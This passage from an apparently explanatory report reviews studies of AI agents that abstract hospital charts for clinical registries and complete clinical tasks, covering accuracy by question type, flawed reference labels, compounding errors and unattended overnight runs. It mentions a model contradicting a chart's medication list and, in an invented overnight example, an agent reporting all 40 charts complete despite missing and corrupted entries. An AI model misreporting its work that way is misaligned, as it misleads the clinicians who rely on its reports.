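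A few random mistakes among 57,192 procedures will hardly change a risk model, but consistent mistakes at one hospital can change its ranking. For example, if an agent records planned catheterisations as emergencies, the hospital's patients will look sicker than they were, and its death rate will look too low once the registry adjusts for how sick patients are.

### How an agent answers one question

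Suppose a man with chest pain comes to the emergency department by ambulance, and the registry has a field for his arrival time. *Configurable Clinical Information Extraction with Agentic RAG* (Çinar-Koraş, Bauer and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent at University Medicine Essen in Germany that could try to fill in such a field.

The agent first selects documents. It can search the whole record by meaning, query the structured data, or list documents with a short preview of the passages most relevant to the question. It opens the documents that look useful and searches again if they don't contain enough information. In this man's record, it might find 13:58 in the ambulance handoff, 14:05 in the triage note and 14:20 in the nursing intake.

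The agent then has to choose an answer in a form the registry accepts. Here it must decide which of the three times fits the registry's definition of arrival. For many other questions, it must pick one code from a fixed list.

Ordinary software can check the answers against each other, for example by rejecting any arrival time after the start of the procedure. Such a rule catches only impossible answers. If the man's catheterisation began at 15:10, all three times would pass. Boussina and colleagues in San Diego relied much more on fixed rules. They wrote the 63 steps of the sepsis measure as a program that called a language model only when a step needed information from the notes.

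Finally, the Essen agent attaches source passages to each value, or leaves the field empty if it finds no evidence. A clinician compares the value with the passages before accepting it. This is much faster than searching the chart, but the clinician can miss evidence the agent didn't cite. If the agent cites the triage note for 14:05, the clinician can confirm that time without learning about the earlier one in the ambulance handoff.

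### Results from two cardiology registries

The most detailed scores come from Matheson and colleagues' August 2026 study, which used 4,715 consensus answers. Of these, 501 came from three patients in the heart-device registry at one academic medical centre, and 4,214 came from 25 patients in the catheterisation registry at another centre.

Experienced abstractors chose which documents the model would receive for each group of questions in the main study, based on the lists of possible sources from the three-patient pilot. For questions about discharge destination, for example, it received only discharge summaries.

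In the main study, people had already chosen these documents, which is the first part of an agent's job, and the model gave a single answer from them. Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered the more complex questions, and Claude Haiku 3.5, a smaller and older model, answered the simpler ones. An agent that chooses its own documents might do worse because it overlooks the right one, or better because it can follow a lead to documents outside the set.

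The model matched the consensus exactly on 87% of questions and partly on 2%. It was wrong on 9%, or about 15 answers per chart, and declined to answer 1%. The abstractors agreed with each other on about 98% of questions before discussion. If each was right in half of the disagreements, each would have matched the consensus about 99% of the time, and the model was wrong roughly nine times as often.

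Before seeing any of the model's answers, the abstractors sorted the questions into six categories by how much clinical reasoning each needs. The table covers the 157 questions that applied to at least 20 patients.

| Category | Example | Questions | Mean accuracy | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medication or event flag | Did the patient go home on a certain drug? | 62 | 96.1% | 78–100% |
| Condition present or absent | Diabetes | 41 | 94.9% | 68–100% |
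| Administrative | Date of birth | 18 | 93.7% | 48–100% |
| Laboratory or physical measurement | Creatinine before the procedure | 10 | 90.1% | 72–100% |
| Clinical interpretation | Reason for the catheterisation visit | 22 | 76.6% | 12–100% |
| Event timing | Time of arrival | 4 | 62.0% | 20–88% |

The 62% for event timing is an average of only four questions. The model scored 88% on when the procedure started, 80% on when it ended, 60% on discharge time and 20% on arrival time. Without arrival time, the average would be 76%, about the same as for clinical interpretation. Matheson and colleagues found no significant difference between the two categories. The study therefore shows a clear gap in accuracy between stated facts and questions that need judgement, but not that timing questions are the hardest.

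For three of the timing questions (arrival, discharge and the start of the procedure), the model also received the entire record instead of a selected set of documents. The extra text may have lowered its scores, but it can't be the whole explanation, because the model still got the start of the procedure right in 22 of 25 charts.

The category names don't always predict difficulty. The model copied the patient's surname correctly every time but scored 48% on another surname, apparently the admitting physician's. A chart names many physicians, so the agent has to work out which one the registry requires. The model scored 72% on body weight, which staff may measure repeatedly.

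The table also leaves out 75 questions that applied to fewer than 20 patients. Mean accuracy was 91.5% for the 157 common questions but 84.0% for all 232, so the rarer ones averaged about 68%. They account for 364 of the 4,214 answers, so they have little effect on the overall accuracy of 89.6%. A hospital that relied on the overall figure could miss that the model did much worse on the rarer questions.

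### Why arrival time and the reason for the visit are hard

Arrival time is difficult because a chart can contain several conflicting times, each accurate for the event it describes. An abstractor checks them against the registry's definition. The model apparently often picked a time from the chart that didn't fit that definition. Matheson and colleagues don't mention any margin for small differences, so an answer 15 minutes off probably counted as wrong.

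An agent tested in Essen also had trouble with dates. Çinar-Koraş and colleagues had it answer 74 questions about each of 99 patients in a lymphoma study, using the open-weight model Qwen 3.6 35B-A3B. Physicians accepted 96.5% of its 7,326 answers. They accepted more than 98% of answers that were a category, a number, or a yes or no, but only 84.3% of dates. For the date of death or last follow-up, they accepted 55 of 99. The agent also left 202 date fields empty, and for about 30% of those, the physicians found a date it had missed.

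Part of the problem was the hospital's data. Çinar-Koraş and colleagues compared the date filed with each document to the date in its text. The two fell on the same day for only 58.8% of documents and differed by more than a day for over a third. An agent that sorts documents by their filed dates can therefore put a patient's history in the wrong order.

To record the reason for the catheterisation visit, the model has to interpret the patient's symptoms, heart tracing, series of blood tests for heart damage and physicians' notes together, and choose a single code. It chose the right code for 3 of 25 charts. With so few charts, its true accuracy is uncertain, but it is unlikely to be much above 30%. The model failed so consistently that it may have misinterpreted the definition or the codes, in which case better instructions could help considerably.

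The model answered both of these questions for every chart. It used its option to decline well on one other question, whether a bypass operation was planned after discharge. There it declined for 6 of 24 patients and was right for 17 of the other 18. Its high recall on most hard questions only reflects how seldom it declined, because in this study's scoring a wrong answer lowers precision but not recall, which falls only when the model gives no answer.

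People may disagree about these questions too. Matheson and colleagues think it more likely that the answers were clear and the model failed to reconcile the documents, because the abstractors agreed on 98% of the 4,214 questions. But that leaves about 84 disagreements, enough for three in each of the 25 charts. Matheson and colleagues didn't record agreement by category, so the abstractors could have often disagreed on arrival time without much effect on the total. On sepsis reporting, Boussina and colleagues cite a study in which three reviewers agreed on "time zero", the moment severe sepsis began, in only 36% of cases.

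### An early result on sepsis

Boussina and colleagues tested their sepsis system on 100 cases that UC San Diego Health had reported between January and May 2022, and published the results in October 2024. The system used SOLAR 10.7B, a small open model that is now old. It had to decide whether each patient's care met the measure, failed it, or wasn't subject to it.

The system agreed with the hospital's reported answer in 90 cases. A physician who reviewed the other ten agreed with the system in four. In two of these, the abstractors had overlooked clear notes about a suspected infection. The system also made mistakes, such as treating palliative radiotherapy as a decision to give comfort care only. If both were right in all 90 cases where they agreed, the system was correct in 94 cases and the hospital in 96.

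The physician also checked nine randomly chosen cases in which the system and the hospital agreed, and found no errors. This is useful evidence, but the sample is small. Even if a quarter of the 90 cases in agreement were wrong, a random sample of nine would contain no errors about 7% of the time.

The system gave the same category for every patient in three separate trials, probably helped by the fixed program around the model. But scoring only the final category is more forgiving than scoring every answer, because a mistake at one of the 63 steps may not change the result. Much of the benefit may also come from reviewing more charts. Only 38 patients counted towards the measure in five months, too few to show where care needed to improve. Software could review every eligible chart soon after discharge.

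### Comparison with breast cancer specialists

Dickerson, McClure and colleagues used much longer charts in their March 2026 preprint, *Fully Automated Abstraction of Longitudinal Breast Oncology Records*. They randomly chose 100 Stanford patients from a group with mostly complex breast cancer, and the median chart had about 3,100 pages. They compared GPT-5, GPT-4o, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro with breast oncologists. A program searched the charts for passages using fixed rules for each question, so the models didn't control the search as an agent would.

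For 99% of patients, the best model agreed with the oncologist on whether the cancer had returned, and for 91% it agreed on the stage at diagnosis. Reconstructing treatment was harder. Patients had received a median of seven lines of therapy, each a drug or combination of drugs prescribed as one stage of treatment. Dickerson and colleagues scored each model-generated list of these lines against an oncologist's list, dividing the number of entries that appeared on both by the number of distinct entries across the two. If each list has seven lines and six match, the score is 6 divided by 8, or 0.75.

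| Compared with the first oncologist | Cancer drugs | Exact lines of therapy |
|---|---|---|
| Second oncologist | 0.95 | 0.86 |
| Best model | 0.91 | 0.77 |
| Second-best model | 0.90 | 0.73 |
| Research coordinators | 0.70 | 0.53 |

The models were nearly as good as the second oncologist at identifying which drugs a patient had received, but clearly worse at grouping them into lines of therapy. All four models did better than the research coordinators who had abstracted the same information in 2022. Whether a model matches "human" abstractors therefore depends heavily on which people it is compared with.

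Dickerson and colleagues also scored dates generously, counting a date as right if it fell within 90 days of the oncologist's. With that limit, the two best models got the date of metastatic recurrence right for 90% and 96% of patients. With a 30-day limit, the figures were 90% and 82%. A 90-day margin is reasonable for a study of survival over many years, but it would be far too wide for a registry that measures how quickly a hospital treats a heart attack.

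Errors in individual charts had little effect on the estimate of the group's survival. Median survival was 78.2 months in both the oncologists' data and the models' data. But the conclusion changed in one comparison, between patients whose tumours lacked hormone receptors and other patients. The first group's risk of death was 1.86 times as high in the oncologists' data (95% confidence interval 1.18 to 2.93) and 1.66 times as high in the best model's data (0.91 to 3.00). These two estimates don't differ significantly, but a researcher with only the model's data couldn't have ruled out equal risks.

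### When the reference answer is wrong

All these scores depend on answers from people, who sometimes miss findings. ConsultantLive's *AI Model Outperforms Clinicians in HCM Registry Data Extraction* reports on a 2026 conference presentation in which an AI tool missed fewer true findings than physicians did when abstracting charts for a registry of hypertrophic cardiomyopathy, a disease that thickens the heart muscle.

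Nachbar, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *Leveraging large language models to populate structured clinical case report forms*, directly measured errors in reference data. Staff at a university hospital in Tübingen, Germany, had already entered data from prostate cancer records for an international radiotherapy study. An expert rechecked the records of ten test patients and had to correct about 7.5% of the values. Ten patients are too few for a precise estimate, but the result shows that routine data can contain more errors than the roughly 2% disagreement between the cardiology abstractors would suggest.

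Missing database entries made Llama-3.1-8B look less accurate than it was. In an earlier set of 90 patients, the model supplied a date for the first assessment of general fitness in 24 cases where the database had none. The scoring counted all 24 as mismatches, but the patients' notes contained the date in 23 of them, and the model's date matched the verified date in 14. A larger version of the model matched the database less often overall, partly because it filled in more fields that staff had left blank. Some of those answers may also have been right.

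An imperfect reference can also make an agent look better than it is. If an abstractor and an agent both copy the same outdated diagnosis from an old note, the agent gets credit for a wrong answer. The two effects combine as follows:

Measured score = true accuracy − share of answers where the agent is right and the reference is wrong + share of answers where both make the same mistake

Suppose a hospital tests two agents on 1,000 answers, and 75 of its reference answers are wrong.

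| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Answers that are truly right | 980 | 900 |
| Right, but the reference is wrong | 70 | 15 |
| Same mistake as the reference | 0 | 60 |
| Measured score | 91.0% | 94.5% |

Agent B makes five times as many mistakes as Agent A but scores higher because it tends to make the same mistakes as the abstractors.

Holmes and colleagues studied RadOnc-GPT, an agent built on GPT-4o that uses a fixed set of functions to search the Mayo Clinic's records. They doubt that registry labels should be treated as a gold standard. They cite an earlier audit of a head and neck cancer registry, which had recorded only 61% of recurrences and tended to miss late ones.

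In one study, an agent looked for cancer recurrence, or for jawbone damage from radiation, in 395 patients. It disagreed with the existing label in 48 cases. Oncologists reviewed these and found that the label was wrong in 30, the agent was wrong in 13, and the evidence was insufficient in five. The review made the most difference for jawbone damage, where the share of the agent's reported cases that appeared to be real rose from 48% to 81%.

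Overall accuracy rose from 87.8% to 95.4% after the review. The published numbers are slightly inconsistent, since 13 errors among the 390 remaining patients would give 96.7%. More importantly, this kind of review can only raise an agent's score. The oncologists didn't reread the 347 cases in which the agent and the label agreed, so any mistakes common to both went undetected. Only one oncologist judged each group of patients, and a second might have decided some borderline cases differently.

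The Essen result may also be too high, because the physicians saw the agent's answer before they judged it, as the clinician did in the NHS medication study. In a fairer test, abstractors would answer the questions without seeing the agent's output, and someone would then review all the disagreements and a random sample of the agreements.

### What vendors claim

Companies that sell registry software report higher accuracy than most of these studies. Carta Healthcare (2026) claimed in a June press release that its platform cuts abstraction time by up to 66% and reaches more than 98% agreement. The agreement figure is for answers that clinicians have checked. Matheson and colleagues, two of whom work for Carta and two of whom advise it, found 89.6% accuracy for the model alone. Carta has a commercial interest in both findings because it sells AI together with human abstractors.

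*Fairview Health Services Selects Layer Health to Automate Enterprise Clinical Registry Abstraction* (Pennic, 2026) reports similar claims from another company, Layer Health, of over 70% less time per chart and more than 98% accuracy. Fairview, a health system in Minneapolis, plans to begin with a stroke registry and then add cancer and cardiology. Layer Health's product page, *Supercharged chart abstraction for clinical registries, pathways and more*, advertises "better-than-human accuracy" and uses the reason for a catheterisation visit as an example. The model in Matheson and colleagues' study got that question right in 12% of charts. Layer Health's system is different and may do much better, but the overall accuracy figure doesn't show how it performs on that question.

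Even 98% accuracy would leave about three wrong answers in a catheterisation chart with 169 questions. *Evaluating Large Language Models for Automated Clinical Abstraction* (Alwakeel, Buck and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar pattern in a registry for blood clots in the lungs. Fewer than 4% of items disagreed, but only a little over 75% of reports agreed completely. A buyer should ask whether a vendor's percentage refers to answers or whole charts, and whether people had corrected the answers first.

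The time savings also need independent measurement. Physicians in the Essen study had the impression that they finished each patient about three times faster, but Çinar-Koraş and colleagues didn't compare the agent with simpler software. The savings depend on how much people still have to check. If a hospital knows its agent is reliable on medication flags, abstractors can spend most of their time on timing and interpretation.

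*The pilot we killed* (Bruce, October 2026) reports that Nebraska Medicine ended a trial of an AI tool for its cancer registry after accuracy peaked near 80%. At that level, about one answer in five is wrong, and registrars have to check every answer unless they can tell in advance which ones are wrong.

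## Why do agents fail whole tasks when most of their steps are right?

Suppose a task has 27 steps and fails if any one of them goes wrong. An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time, independently of the others, will complete 76% of such tasks. At 98% per step, it will complete only 58%. For n steps with a success rate of p each, the rule is:

Share of tasks completed = pⁿ

| Success per step | Tasks of 7 steps completed | Tasks of 27 steps completed |
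|---|---|---|
| 99.8% | 99% | 95% |
| 99% | 93% | 76% |
| 98% | 87% | 58% |
| 95% | 70% | 25% |
| 90% | 48% | 6% |

This effect is known as compounding error. To complete 95% of 27-step tasks, an agent could make only about one mistake in 500 steps.

Real runs don't follow the formula exactly, partly because an agent can repair some of its mistakes. If it sends an order with a required field missing, the record server rejects the order with an error message, and the agent can try again. Rejected entries of this kind were the untuned model's main failure in *Cura 1T* (2026), a report by the developers of a healthcare language model. An agent that gets 98% of steps right at first and repairs half of its mistakes does as well as one that gets 99% right and repairs none.

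Other mistakes produce no error message and spoil the steps that follow. If an agent overlooks the 119 µmol/L creatinine result of the man with pneumonia, it will calculate no rise, find no kidney injury and not question his vancomycin. Each of those later steps is correct for the data the agent has. *PatientFlowSynth* (2026), a test of agents that search charts, lists other silent errors, such as finding the right entries but misreading their status, or claiming that something is absent after an incomplete search.

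### One hundred consultations from Stanford

The case of the woman whose adrenal glands produced too little cortisol comes from PhysicianBench, which Stanford researchers published in May 2026. Liu and colleagues based it on electronic consultations, in which a primary care physician asks a specialist about a patient, and the specialist reads the record and replies with advice. They started with 185 cases and ended with 100 tasks from 21 specialties. Each case had to involve at least two steps of reasoning and several kinds of data. Eleven physicians then checked the tasks against the specialists' original answers.

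The tasks have 670 checkpoints in total, or about seven each. The adrenal task has six, which Liu and colleagues show on the project's website. The agent must retrieve the woman's history and test results, judge whether her hydrocortisone dose is adequate, propose a new dose, order a cardiology referral, plan for what happens if she doesn't improve, and write everything up.

The grading method depends on the checkpoint. For the referral, a program looks for the order in the record. For a number such as a stroke-risk score, a language model finds the figure in the agent's text and a program compares it with the correct one. A language model also grades reasoning and written plans against a list of required points. The agent completes a task only if it passes every checkpoint.

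Twelve models attempted every task three times. Pass@1 is the average share of tasks a model completed per attempt, and pass^3 is the share it completed in all three. The table shows eight models. The other four had a pass@1 between 6.0% and 16.7%.

| Model | Pass@1 | Pass^3 | Average tool calls per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 46.3% | 28% | 42 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 31.7% | 18% | 25 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 29.3% | 18% | 16 |
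| GPT-5.4 | 27.7% | 13% | 40 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 23.0% | 9% | 22 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 18.7% | 6% | 35 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 17.0% | 5% | 42 |
| Grok-4.20 | 5.3% | 1% | 17 |

Liu and colleagues think GPT-5.5 did better than Claude Opus 4.6 partly because it searched the record more thoroughly. But searching more isn't enough by itself, since Kimi-K2.6 made as many tool calls as GPT-5.5 and completed far fewer tasks. Claude Opus 4.7 came third with only 16 calls per task.

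### The same step accuracy can give very different results

Tang and Wang (2026), in *MedHarnessBench*, ran eight models on the same 100 tasks and also measured the share of subtasks each model passed. GPT-5.5 passed 80% and Claude Sonnet 5 passed 78%, but their whole-task scores were much further apart, at 38% and 17%.

The difference comes from how the mistakes are distributed across tasks. Suppose an agent attempts 100 tasks with seven checkpoints each and fails 140 of the 700 checkpoints, so its accuracy per checkpoint is 80%. It completes 80 tasks if all its failures are in the other 20, but none if every task contains at least one failure. GPT-5.5's mistakes must have been concentrated in fewer tasks, while Claude Sonnet 5 more often failed a task that it had otherwise done well.

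This also means that errors that spread from step to step lower the whole-task score less than they seem to. An early mistake that causes three later ones fails four checkpoints but only one task, while four unrelated mistakes could each fail a different task.

The whole-task scores should be read with some caution. Tang and Wang call them Pass@3, an estimate of the chance that at least one of three runs succeeds. But all 16 of their PhysicianBench scores correspond to whole numbers of tasks, which their formula would rarely produce, so the scores may measure something slightly different. Their 38% for GPT-5.5 is also well below the 57.4% Pass@3 that Liu and colleagues reported for it. Comparisons between models are therefore safer within one study than across the two.

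### What three runs of the same task show

GPT-5.5 completed 28% of tasks three times in a row. If it had the same 46.3% chance of completing every task, and each run were independent, it would have completed only about 10% three times in a row (0.463³). Liu and colleagues don't publish how many tasks it completed once or twice, but only one set of counts fits all their scores.

| Successful runs out of three | Tasks expected with equal odds | Tasks for GPT-5.5 |
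|---|---|---|
| Three | 10 | 28 |
| Two | 35 | 21 |
| One | 40 | 13 |
| None | 15 | 38 |

GPT-5.5 therefore completed some tasks fairly dependably and others hardly ever. Another attempt might help on the 34 tasks with one or two successes, but it would probably produce another wrong answer on most of the 38 with none. A hospital that saw only the 46.3% might mistake any failed run for bad luck and expect another attempt to fix it.

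Repetition also helps only if somebody can tell which run was right. Software that compared three runs and kept the answer at least two agreed on would get only 49 tasks right (the 28 and 21 that at least two runs got right), even if it always recognised matching answers. That is barely more than a single run gets right. And if the agent makes the same mistake in all three runs, their agreement will look like confirmation.

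Three runs are too few to establish that an agent is dependable on any one task. An agent that completes a task 80% of the time has about an even chance of three successes in a row, so it may be less dependable on some of the 28 than its results suggest. An agent that completes a task only 20% of the time also has about an even chance of failing it three times in a row. A hospital would need 59 consecutive successes to show with 95% confidence that an agent completes a particular task at least 95% of the time.

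### Where the runs went wrong

Across the 12 models, clinical reasoning accounted for about 50% of failed checkpoints. Creating orders and other entries accounted for 19%, documentation for 18% and data retrieval for 12%. For GPT-5.5, reasoning accounted for 43% of failed checkpoints and documentation for 28%. Liu and colleagues conclude that reasoning is the main bottleneck.

However, these are shares of all failures, not failure rates. Three of the six checkpoints in the adrenal task test reasoning, so an agent that was equally likely to fail at every checkpoint would also have half its failures on reasoning. If other tasks are built the same way, reasoning may be no harder for the agents than the rest of the work.

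Liu and colleagues compared GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 more closely. When these models failed on reasoning, they had usually identified the right problem but left out a detail, such as a dose, a monitoring plan or a safety warning. They seldom reached an outright wrong conclusion. Most documentation failures resulted from earlier mistakes, and most retrieval failures occurred because the agent never searched for the data.

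When agents failed on orders, they typically wrote the correct action in the note but never created the order in the record. Tang and Wang's results show a similar weakness. They scored seven aspects of how the agents worked, and GPT-5.5's lowest score on the PhysicianBench tasks, 0.46 out of 1, was for checking important conditions before acting and confirming afterwards that the record had changed. Ordinary software could check for missing orders by comparing the agent's plan with the record, while better medical knowledge wouldn't necessarily fix the problem.

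Claude Opus 4.6 also sometimes contradicted the chart. In one case, it said a patient was not taking a proton pump inhibitor, a drug that reduces stomach acid, although the record listed one (pantoprazole). In medication reconciliation, a contradiction like this would put an error in the medication list. GPT-5.5 was more likely to report what the record contained and to cover every required point.

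Claude Opus 4.6 failed four of the six checkpoints in the adrenal task through a combination of related and unrelated mistakes. Long-term steroid eye drops and opioids had suppressed the hormone signals that normally make the woman's adrenal glands produce cortisol. The agent saw a high level of renin, a hormone involved in controlling blood pressure, and concluded that the glands themselves were diseased.

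The agent therefore recommended fludrocortisone, which replaces aldosterone, a hormone her body was still producing. The drug can raise blood pressure, and hers had already reached 164/86. The wrong diagnosis then appeared in the final plan, so a single mistake caused the agent to fail both a reasoning checkpoint and the documentation checkpoint. The missing cardiology referral was a separate mistake, because the diagnosis didn't prevent the agent from creating the order. This run wasn't typical, since wrong conclusions were rare.

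### Instructions that the agent doesn't follow

An agent can leave out a required detail even when its written instructions include it. *MedSkill-E2* (Hua, Wei and colleagues, 2026) gave nine models a written procedure for each of 154 tasks, including clinical calculations and screening research papers. The agent could see a short description of the procedure and decide whether to open and follow it.

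| Condition | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| No written procedure | 19% |
| Procedure available, agent decides whether to use it | 38% |
| Agent told to read the procedure and apply its steps | 82% |

Most of the tasks came from public tests, and Hua and colleagues kept only those that an agent had failed on its own and completed when told to follow the procedure. The results therefore don't show how common the problem is, only that it can be severe and that an agent given a registry's definitions may not apply them.

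The software around the model made a large difference when agents could decide for themselves whether to use the procedure. The same nine models averaged 26% accuracy in Anthropic's Claude Code and 50% in OpenAI's Codex. When agents were instructed to follow the procedure, the two programs differed by less than two percentage points. A test of a model in one program may therefore be a poor guide to how it will perform in another.

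A general reminder to use the procedure didn't close the gap. Hua and colleagues did better by comparing failed and successful runs of the same task and rewriting the procedure to prevent the mistakes they found. This raised accuracy by 33 to 55 percentage points on new tasks of the same kind, without any change to the model. A hospital could use the same method on its own instructions, but would need tasks with known answers.

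### How much the PhysicianBench score means

PhysicianBench is demanding. Its tasks come from questions that a primary care physician chose to send to a specialist, and an agent fails a task whether it omits one monitoring instruction or recommends a harmful drug. So GPT-5.5's score doesn't mean that 54% of its plans would have hurt someone. Liu and colleagues didn't have physicians attempt the same tasks under the same conditions, and a good specialist might well leave out some of the required points too.

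Grading errors compound the same way agent errors do. If graders wrongly failed 2% of correct checkpoints, a flawless agent would be credited with completing about 87% of tasks with seven checkpoints. Graders that were too lenient would inflate the completion rate.

The researchers altered real patient records to protect privacy. They shifted laboratory values slightly, removed some diagnoses and other coded entries at random, and added irrelevant ones. Physicians checked that each record still fitted its task, but the changes could have made some cases harder or easier than the originals.

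PhysicianBench doesn't directly test whether agents can reconcile medications, analyze lab results over years, or abstract charts for registries. Its closest tasks are the 26 on prescribing, and GPT-5.5 completed 41% of them. Liu and colleagues list medication management in hospital as an area for future versions.

Errors probably compound to different degrees in the three chart tasks. In lab trend analysis, each step depends on earlier ones, so a mistake at any point can make the final answer wrong. Registry answers depend less on one another. A wrong arrival time doesn't change the patient's creatinine, so a chart with three errors among 169 answers can still be useful for research.

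In medication reconciliation, each drug is a separate entry, but the patient needs the whole list to be right. If an agent got 88% of entries fully correct, as MIRA did, and its errors were independent, only about 28% of ten-drug lists would be free of mistakes.

### Why scores on shorter tasks were so much higher

Agents did better on an earlier Stanford test, MedAgentBench. It contains 300 tasks written by physicians, such as finding a patient's latest test result or ordering a drug, in a simulated record system with 100 patient profiles. The best of 12 models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet v2, completed about 70% of the tasks, according to Stanford HAI's *Stanford Develops Real-World Benchmarks for Healthcare AI Agents* (2025). GPT-4o came second with 64%.

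Scores then rose quickly, partly because of better software. Chen, Postelnik and colleagues reached 91% with GPT-4.1 in *MedAgentBench v2*. The original agent had to write its own web requests to the record system and often got the format wrong, so they gave it ready-made search and order functions. They also added a calculator and told the agent to plan before acting.

Some of the remaining errors came from ambiguous instructions. In one task, the agent had to check a patient's potassium, order replacement potassium if the level was low, and "pair this order" with a blood test the next morning. The agent planned the blood test even for patients with normal potassium. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that a person could read the instruction that way too. Another task required a new HbA1c test, which measures long-term blood sugar, if the last one was more than a year old, but didn't specify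 what to do if the patient had never had one.

Chen and colleagues next gave the agent a memory. After a failure, the software compared the agent's answer with the correct one and added a rule to its instructions, such as treating a missing HbA1c result as more than a year old. The success rate rose to 98%. Adding rules this way is a realistic way for an agent to learn a hospital's conventions, but MedAgentBench made it unusually easy. It has only ten types of task, with 30 near-identical versions of each, so one new rule can fix many failures.

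By July 2026, the best scores on MedAgentBench were close to the maximum. *Cura 1T* gives task completion rates of 94.0% for the developers' own model, 93.7% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 89.4% for GPT-5.5. GPT-5.5's completion rate on PhysicianBench was much lower, at 46%.

Compounding alone could produce a drop of that size. An agent that gets each stage of a seven-stage task right 89.4% of the time will complete about 46% of such tasks. The close match is partly a coincidence, since a PhysicianBench checkpoint isn't equivalent to a MedAgentBench task. But the calculation shows why a high score on short tasks is weak evidence that an agent can handle a long one.

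MedAgentBench also requires relatively few changes to the record. Only 67 of its 300 tasks require the agent to create an entry, according to *MedToolFault and MedGuard* (2026), which reused the benchmark's tasks to test how agents recover from faulty tools. An agent that failed all 67 but passed the rest would score 78%.

Chen and colleagues argue that agents need to be more than 95% accurate for clinical use. How strict that standard is depends on whether it applies to whole tasks or single steps. If a ward gives an agent 20 tasks a day, 95% accuracy on whole tasks means an average of one failure a day. If the 95% applies to single steps, the agent would complete only a quarter of 27-step tasks.

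### Newer models and harder tests

The 46% result comes from a model released in April 2026, and more recent systems may well score higher. In June, Liu and colleagues' public leaderboard still listed only the 12 original models.

Better software around the model can also help, although its effect is uncertain. Tang and Wang built a layer that helps the agent collect evidence, tracks unfinished steps and checks that actions have taken effect. On the 100 PhysicianBench tasks, it raised GPT-5.5's score from 38% to 45% and Kimi K2.7 Code's from 2% to 15%, but lowered Qwen3.7-Max's from 20% to 19%.

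In a separate comparison on 20 of the 100 tasks, the same layer raised GPT-5.5's score from 31% to 72%, a gain of about eight tasks. The gain on all 100 tasks was only seven, so either the results varied a lot between runs or the layer made GPT-5.5 worse on the other 80. The gain on all 100 tasks is the better estimate.

*HealthAgentBench* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), from Microsoft Research, includes newer models. Claude Opus 5.5 completed 57.3% of the 75 tasks, while GPT-6 Astra and Claude Sonnet 5.5 each completed 50.7%. With one attempt per task, the five-task lead could easily be chance. The scores aren't comparable with those on PhysicianBench because many HealthAgentBench tasks involve X-rays, scans or tissue slides.

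HealthAgentBench combines several questions into one task and requires every answer to be right, so that an agent can't pass by guessing. Its record audits use MIMIC-IV data with planted errors, such as impossible measurements, and the agent must find all the required ones. An agent that found 19 out of 20 would fail, although a hospital might find those 19 useful. These audits were among the hardest tasks for the agents, and they are the closest to the exhaustive checking that registry work requires.

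*ClinEnv* (Lu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tests models on a series of decisions from real hospital admissions. At each stage, the model has to request information before choosing diagnoses, drugs and procedures. The best of seven models had an F1 score of 0.31, though the scoring matches choices to standard medical codes and may give no credit for a reasonable alternative treatment. Models that gathered information well didn't necessarily make better decisions, so a hospital that inspects only an agent's searches could approve a run whose conclusions are wrong.

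## What can go wrong when an agent works overnight without supervision?

An agent that works overnight runs into lost connections, server restarts and late results, and nobody is at the screen to notice them. In an invented example, a hospital's agent fills in the catheterisation registry while the abstractors are at home. On a Tuesday evening it receives 40 procedures on 39 patients, because one man came back for a second stent. Each procedure requires about 169 answers, so the agent should produce nearly 6,800 by morning. It searches the hospital's record and saves its answers in a separate registry database.

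| Time | Event | Result without safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| 20:10 | The agent misreads the registry's definition of a current smoker | The same misreading in all 40 charts |
| 21:30 | The agent reads chart 6; at 23:05 a partner hospital sends that patient's last creatinine | The registry entry lacks the value |
| 22:55 | The agent starts chart 12 with chart 11 still in its input | Patient 12 gets patient 11's creatinine |
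| 23:40 | Chart 15 is the first with a new template for the procedure report | A wrong dose of contrast dye from here on |
| 01:10 | The laboratory interface fails for 75 minutes | "No results" in charts 21 to 25 |
| 03:10 | A server restarts while the agent is saving chart 28 | Two entries for chart 28 |
| 04:25 | Chart 33 is too long, and the agent gives up on it | No entry for chart 33 |
| 06:30 | The agent finishes | A message that all 40 charts are complete |

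Ordinary software can prevent or expose most of these failures, and little of it needs a better language model.

### One misreading, 40 charts

Before the agent starts, a program should check that the queue contains the same number of procedures as the catheterisation laboratory's log. A queue that listed each patient number only once would have 39 entries and omit the second stent procedure for a patient who had two.

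The smoking error is harder to see. Suppose the registry counts anyone who smoked in the past year as a current smoker, but the agent counts only people who smoke now. It applies this reading to every chart but gets a wrong answer only for patients who recently quit. If the batch includes six such patients, an abstractor who checks three random charts has a 61% chance of missing all of them. With ten charts, the chance is still 15%.

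The hospital can do better by choosing the test charts deliberately. Each batch then includes a few old charts with consensus answers, including one for a patient who quit smoking four months before the procedure. If the agent gets that patient's smoking status wrong, the software holds back the smoking answers for the whole batch until somebody corrects the instructions.

### Keeping patients apart

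In the valsartan example, the software appended every search result to the conversation. If the agent works through the whole batch in one conversation, it starts chart 12 with data from the 11 charts before it. It may then copy a creatinine value from the wrong patient, and the value won't look out of place.

The usual way to avoid mixing up patients' records is for the software to start a new conversation for each patient, containing only the instructions and that patient's chart. The software, not the model, should also fill in the patient number on every search and reject any result with a different number. These measures don't help if a clerk has scanned one patient's letter into another's chart. A program can catch some of those cases by comparing the name and date of birth in the letter with those in the record.

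### When "no results" means no connection

A FHIR server returns an empty list when a search finds no matches, and it should return an error when a search fails. But other software often sits between the agent and the laboratory's data, and it may time out after 30 seconds and return an empty list instead of an error. The agent then records that five patients had no creatinine test after their procedure. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (2026) describes a broader form of this failure, in which an agent doesn't notice that something failed to load, or loaded only partly, and bases its later steps on the mistake.

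The search tool should report whether it found results, completed the search without finding any, or failed. The agent may answer "none" only in the second case. After every chart, the software can also run a control search on a test patient whose record always contains results. If that search finds nothing, the interface is down, and the software returns every chart processed since the last successful control search to the queue.

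A stop rule also guards against failures that nobody foresaw, by halting the run when errors or missing values suddenly become more common. Suppose 4% of patients normally have no creatinine value after the procedure. In batches of 40, a rule that stops the run after three such patients in a row would cause a false alarm on only about one night in 400, and it would have stopped this run at chart 23.

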